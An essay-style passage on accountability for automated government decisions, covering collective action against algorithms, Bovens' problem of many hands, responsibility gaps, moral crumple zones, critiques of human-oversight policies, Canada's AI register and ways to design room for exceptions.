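People who depend most on a system have the most to lose by refusing it. If Australian job seekers jointly boycotted their appointments, each would risk an automatic suspension of payments, while the government would save money. A delivery driver whose rent is due tomorrow may have to take a $3 order, while a driver with savings can wait for a $7 one. A strike fund could cover some of the loss, though it would have to pay people who are scattered across the country and may never meet. England's pupils risked much less by protesting, because they already had the results they objected to and ministers could not realistically lower their grades for marching.

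Some of the harm falls on people outside the dispute. When drivers hold out for higher pay, customers wait and restaurants have to keep food warm. If residents file false reports to keep a navigation app from sending cars down their street, the cars go down other people's streets. A group that gets its members tagged as database administrators pushes other freelancers down the list, including some who have the skill the members lack.

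Hardt and colleagues also describe a less harmful aim a group could have, which is to make a program ignore a feature of the data, such as a demographic characteristic. Members supply examples labelled as if the feature did not matter. People who benefited from the feature would lose that advantage, but they would have a weak complaint if the advantage was unfair. This method requires more knowledge than planting a symbol, because members must estimate which label each person would have received without the feature. They can estimate this better by pooling their data.

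Secrecy makes such action harder to justify. Pupils who protest in public give ministers, teachers and other pupils a chance to answer them, and people who openly break a law let others judge their reasons. Freelancers who hide a symbol in their CVs don't let the people they displace do either, but if they announced the symbol, the platform could delete it.

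## Who answers for the decision: accountability and the design of exceptions

An institution can avoid explaining itself without keeping anything secret, because dozens of people may have shaped a single decision and each can truthfully say that others did the rest.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as an actor's obligation to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The actor may be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum may be a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that only publishes its statistics online is transparent, but this is not enough for accountability because no particular forum gets to question it. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman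 can usually only recommend a change, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

### One stopped payment and five people

Suppose the woman who came at two o'clock instead of nine loses her payment. As in Australia, the law says officials "may" stop it, but the software stops it as soon as a clerk records that she had no accepted excuse. A private company built the software to the department's specification.

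| | What they knew | What they could have done | Who can question them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Circumstances vary, so the law should say "may" | Ask how officials would make the choice | Voters |
| Designer | The specification had no step for the choice | Add one, or ask a lawyer what "may" required | Senior officials |
| Supplier | The program stopped payments automatically | Warn the department | The department, under the contract |
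| Manager | Clerks had a few minutes for each case | Allow more time and report recurring problems | Senior officials |
| Clerk | She had come at two | Book a new appointment for two o'clock | The manager |

The clerk knew the most about the woman but was the least able to change the program, while the designer, who could have protected everyone in her position, had never heard of her. All five also have an excuse. For example, the legislator did provide for a choice, and the supplier built what the department ordered.

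Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the whole organisation to account, as a tribunal does when it orders the department to pay her. She gets her money without having to find out who left out the step, but perhaps nobody ever does. The forum can instead question the person at the top, who then questions subordinates in private. It can hold every member of the organisation responsible for everything, which Bovens thinks suits only small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed. Bovens considers this the fairest approach, but it depends on evidence of who did what.

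The evidence about the clerk is likely to be better than the evidence about the designer. The software may store the clerk's name beside the entry, while the people at a design meeting may not take notes. In the Australian case, the Ombudsman found no record of how the payments agency had concluded that the new law would not affect its work.

Forums also apply different tests. A court asks whether stopping the payment was lawful, while an auditor may ask whether the system saved money. AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), which discusses a book on automated government decisions, reports that legal challenges have had mixed success. It describes parliamentary committees, ombudsmen and auditors as working alongside the courts. A private supplier may escape most of this scrutiny because it answers mainly to its customer.

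### When nobody could have predicted the result

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a more basic difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, but that nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, and we cannot fairly hold them morally responsible for behaviour they could not have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

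The software behind the Australian cancellations does not fit this description, because it followed its specification, and anyone who had compared the specification with the new law could have predicted the result. The argument applies better to a language model that reads claimants' explanations. Its developer cannot predict how it will treat a man who was late because a register listed him as dead.

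*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms, distinguishes several gaps that can occur here. A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame for the harm, and a moral accountability gap exists if nobody can explain the decision to others. An active responsibility gap exists before the harm, if nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it. An agency could close this last gap by assigning someone to read unusual claims, even if the model remained unpredictable.

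Others doubt that learning machines create a gap in blame. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) discusses a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander could foresee that the weapon might make mistakes, though not that particular death, and the death would not have happened without the decision to start the weapon. In a benefit office, a clerk may start the program each morning, so the argument is convincing only if "starting" means deciding to use the system for this purpose, which senior officials do.

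Those officials can explain why they chose the system, how they tested it and what they did to catch errors. A forum can judge these answers even if no one can explain a particular output. This resolves most of the objection to holding people responsible for systems that learn, but the claimant may still never learn why the model rejected his explanation.

Responsibility can also disappear for ordinary organisational reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the denial of food rations under Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and applies two conditions for human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons. The system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and an identifiable person should bear effective responsibility for the outcome. The ration shops met neither condition, since the system did not respond to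 the constitutional commitment to food and no identifiable person was responsible for the refusal. This failure did not depend on machine learning. The government could have given a named person in each district the duty and the power to release the food.

A legislature can also require compensation without proof of blame. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) discusses assigning responsibility and liability for learning robots as a matter of policy. Automatic compensation would help the woman pay her rent, but someone would still need a reason to correct the software. Matthias has since put more emphasis on power. The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

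### The person nearest the machine

In practice, people often do find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

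*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the loss of Air France flight 447. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification process covered, so investigators had no recognised category for what went wrong with it. That left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. A benefit department can create the same situation if, like Australia's, it tests software only against its specification. When a payment is then wrongly stopped, the clerk's entry is the obvious place to look for a mistake.

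Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, the software's vendors and the police chief then blamed the staff who had used the result.

Two experiments suggest that this tendency extends beyond the tactics of managers and suppliers. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI system share responsibility, people shift it onto the person, even when they are that person. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left each participant with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be. If claimants and clerks think the same way,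 a supplier may attract no extra blame for leaving a clerk only one option.

The nearest person can also deserve the blame. Some Dutch officials pursued families without any help from software. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers four conditions that help to decide who is to blame. An effective overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. The first three together make the overseer morally responsible. The paper warns against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. By this standard, the clerk is not to blame if the software offered no way to keep the woman's payment going. But a clerk who knew she had come, had the time and authority to book a new appointment, and didn't bother would share the blame with the designer.

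### Oversight as an excuse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted full automation, and others required staff to keep discretion or to have meaningful involvement. Green found that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. In Green's view, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial systems look safe enough to adopt, and give agencies and suppliers someone else to blame.

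Green had experimental evidence for the first flaw. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 study in which Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. More recently, Green has pointed to reviewers' working conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes the remark that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

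Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision before buying or building one, which depends partly on how much discretion the decision needs. If the agency relied on staff to catch mistakes, it would need evidence that they could, for example from experiments that test the staff and the system together. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and could reject it. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) makes a related proposal for courts. It argues that judges may lack full control over such systems and should not bear sole responsibility for overseeing them, so dedicated bodies should share the work.

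Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed. Operators have caught errors in several studies, and researchers are learning which conditions help. The Colorado child protection trial partly supports them, since teams that saw a risk score chose better than teams without one. But it also supports Green, because it is the kind of test an agency would have to run, and it took well over a year.

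A second difficulty with Green's proposal is that nobody can test in advance how staff will handle a situation that nobody has imagined. Advance review could stop plainly unsuitable systems and establish that unforeseen cases will reach a person who has time for them, but that person would still be needed.

Reviews can also become a formality. Canada has required federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems since 2019, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

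### What Canada's register leaves out

In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of AI systems that federal bodies were using or developing. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government.

The register is useful for tracing suppliers. Government bodies developed 43.3% of the systems themselves and outside companies developed 38.1%, including 46 systems from Microsoft. The register is less informative about data, since 24.4% of entries do not specify a source.

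Government employees are the intended users of 86.3% of the systems, but a tool for staff can still affect the public by determining whom employees investigate. For example, the border agency's SSAName3 flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag, so a traveller who reads it cannot tell whether an officer may ignore the flag or has to act on it.

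This omission is typical. Some entries state that a person makes the final decision, but few describe staff training, how often the system is likely to be wrong or what staff should do if they disagree with it. Another tool picks out employment insurance cases in which recalculating the benefit would change nothing. If staff then leave those cases alone, the important judgement was made when the tool selected them, even though an official still has full authority over the benefit.

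The register also has no entry for Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process visa applications and that critics have discussed widely. Das and colleagues could not establish whether the government had left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, an applicant who searches the register for Chinook will find nothing.

The study is limited because the researchers read descriptions of systems and did not watch anyone use them, so an entry that omits discretion is not evidence that staff have none. They also looked for discretion and training because their analytical framework includes them, whereas an inventory may reasonably leave them to other documents, provided someone publishes those documents. The government could add a few facts to each entry, such as who may override the system, how many cases that person handles in a day and where an affected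 person can object. A journalist or a member of parliament would then know whom to question.

### Five ways to make room for exceptions

The authority and time to override an automated decision come first because the other arrangements depend on them. The best evidence that they help comes from Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff could disagree with a faulty risk score and had the family's records to check it against. Authority has to come with information, since most of the bail judges used theirs badly after hearing almost nothing from the defendant. *TechDispatch on human oversight* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also recommends adequate training and support for operators.

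The time needed for review depends on how many cases a person has to read. If an agency receives 10,000 late claims a year, spending ten extra minutes on each would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a full-time job. Spending ten minutes on only the 200 most unusual claims would take 33 hours. But an official who sees only the strangest cases may lose the experience needed to judge them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee AI through practice, and that AI is now doing the work that gave them that practice. To keep staff in practice, an agency could have them decide some ordinary cases without the software's advice, though those decisions would be slower.

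A written reason lets a supervisor or a court assess an override, and helps the people who wrote the rule see where it fails. Having to give reasons may also make staff check the software more carefully, but the Polish counsellors had to give them only when they changed the software's result, which made it easier to agree with it. Green says that combining written reasons with a supervisor's approval still needs to be evaluated.

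Suppose 200 claimants a year deserve an exception, and staff grant 150 if they don't have to record anything but only 90 if they do.

| | Helped in the first year | Helped after two years | Helped after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Records, and a new rule after one year covers all 200 | 90 | 290 | 490 |
| Records, and nobody changes the rule | 90 | 180 | 270 |

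On these invented figures, recording is worthwhile only if someone uses the records, and even then it takes more than two years to make up for the people staff stopped helping. An agency can reduce this loss by asking staff for one line instead of a full justification. It can also ask for that line in a random sample of cases where staff accept the recommendation, so that agreeing is not always less work.

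People whose cases don't fit the form need a way to explain them before the software refuses their claims. For a man wrongly listed as dead, the simplest route is a "none of these" box that sends his claim to an official. One American county has a similar route that lets workers request priority for a homeless person, though they rarely use it. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who use such routes get better decisions.

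Software can select some cases for human review. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a program proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the correct one. If the set contains a single answer, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it contains several, a person chooses among them, which has produced more accurate results in certain tasks. The method works for borderline cases of a familiar kind, but it could do harm in a true gap, where the right answer may not be among those the program can propose. A box that claimants fill in themselves avoids this weakness, but some people will use it to jump the queue, and others with good reasons will not know how to express them.

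**Audits of accepted recommendations as well as overrides.** An auditor who examines only overrides can completely misjudge an office. In the example of the three imaginary offices with 1,000 proposals each, A's software was good, B's was poor, and staff in C mostly overrode good advice.

| | Errors expected in 50 accepted proposals | Errors among overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Office A | 0.1 | 0 of 6 |
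| Office B | 10 | 0 of 6 |
| Office C | 0.3 | 165 of 180 |

An auditor could tell A from B by reading 50 accepted proposals, but would find the problem in C only by reading the overrides. Australia provides some evidence that a second look finds mistakes. Its payments agency rejected many of the failures that providers reported, but only after speaking to the job seekers. An auditor who reads only the file will miss whatever the first official didn't write down, so a thorough audit has to include calls to some of the people affected. This costs more, and two auditors may still disagree about a case that no rule covers.

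**A duty to amend a rule after repeated exceptions.** An agency could be required to review a rule once staff have made, say, 20 exceptions to it for the same reason, and then either change the rule or publish its reasons for keeping it. If the rule is in a statute, the agency would report to the legislature instead. This would help people who never ask for an exception, and would spare officials from solving the same problem every week. Nobody seems to have tested such a duty. Britain had no such duty when ministers changed the rules on early paydays, which they did only after losing in court.

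Each amendment makes the rules longer and creates new borderline cases, and a change to the software can introduce new errors, as one repair did in Australia. Twenty exceptions may also reflect favouritism instead of a bad rule, so someone should read the cases before changing anything. A manager who wants to avoid a review might tell staff to refuse the twentieth request. Counting refused requests as well as granted ones would remove that incentive.
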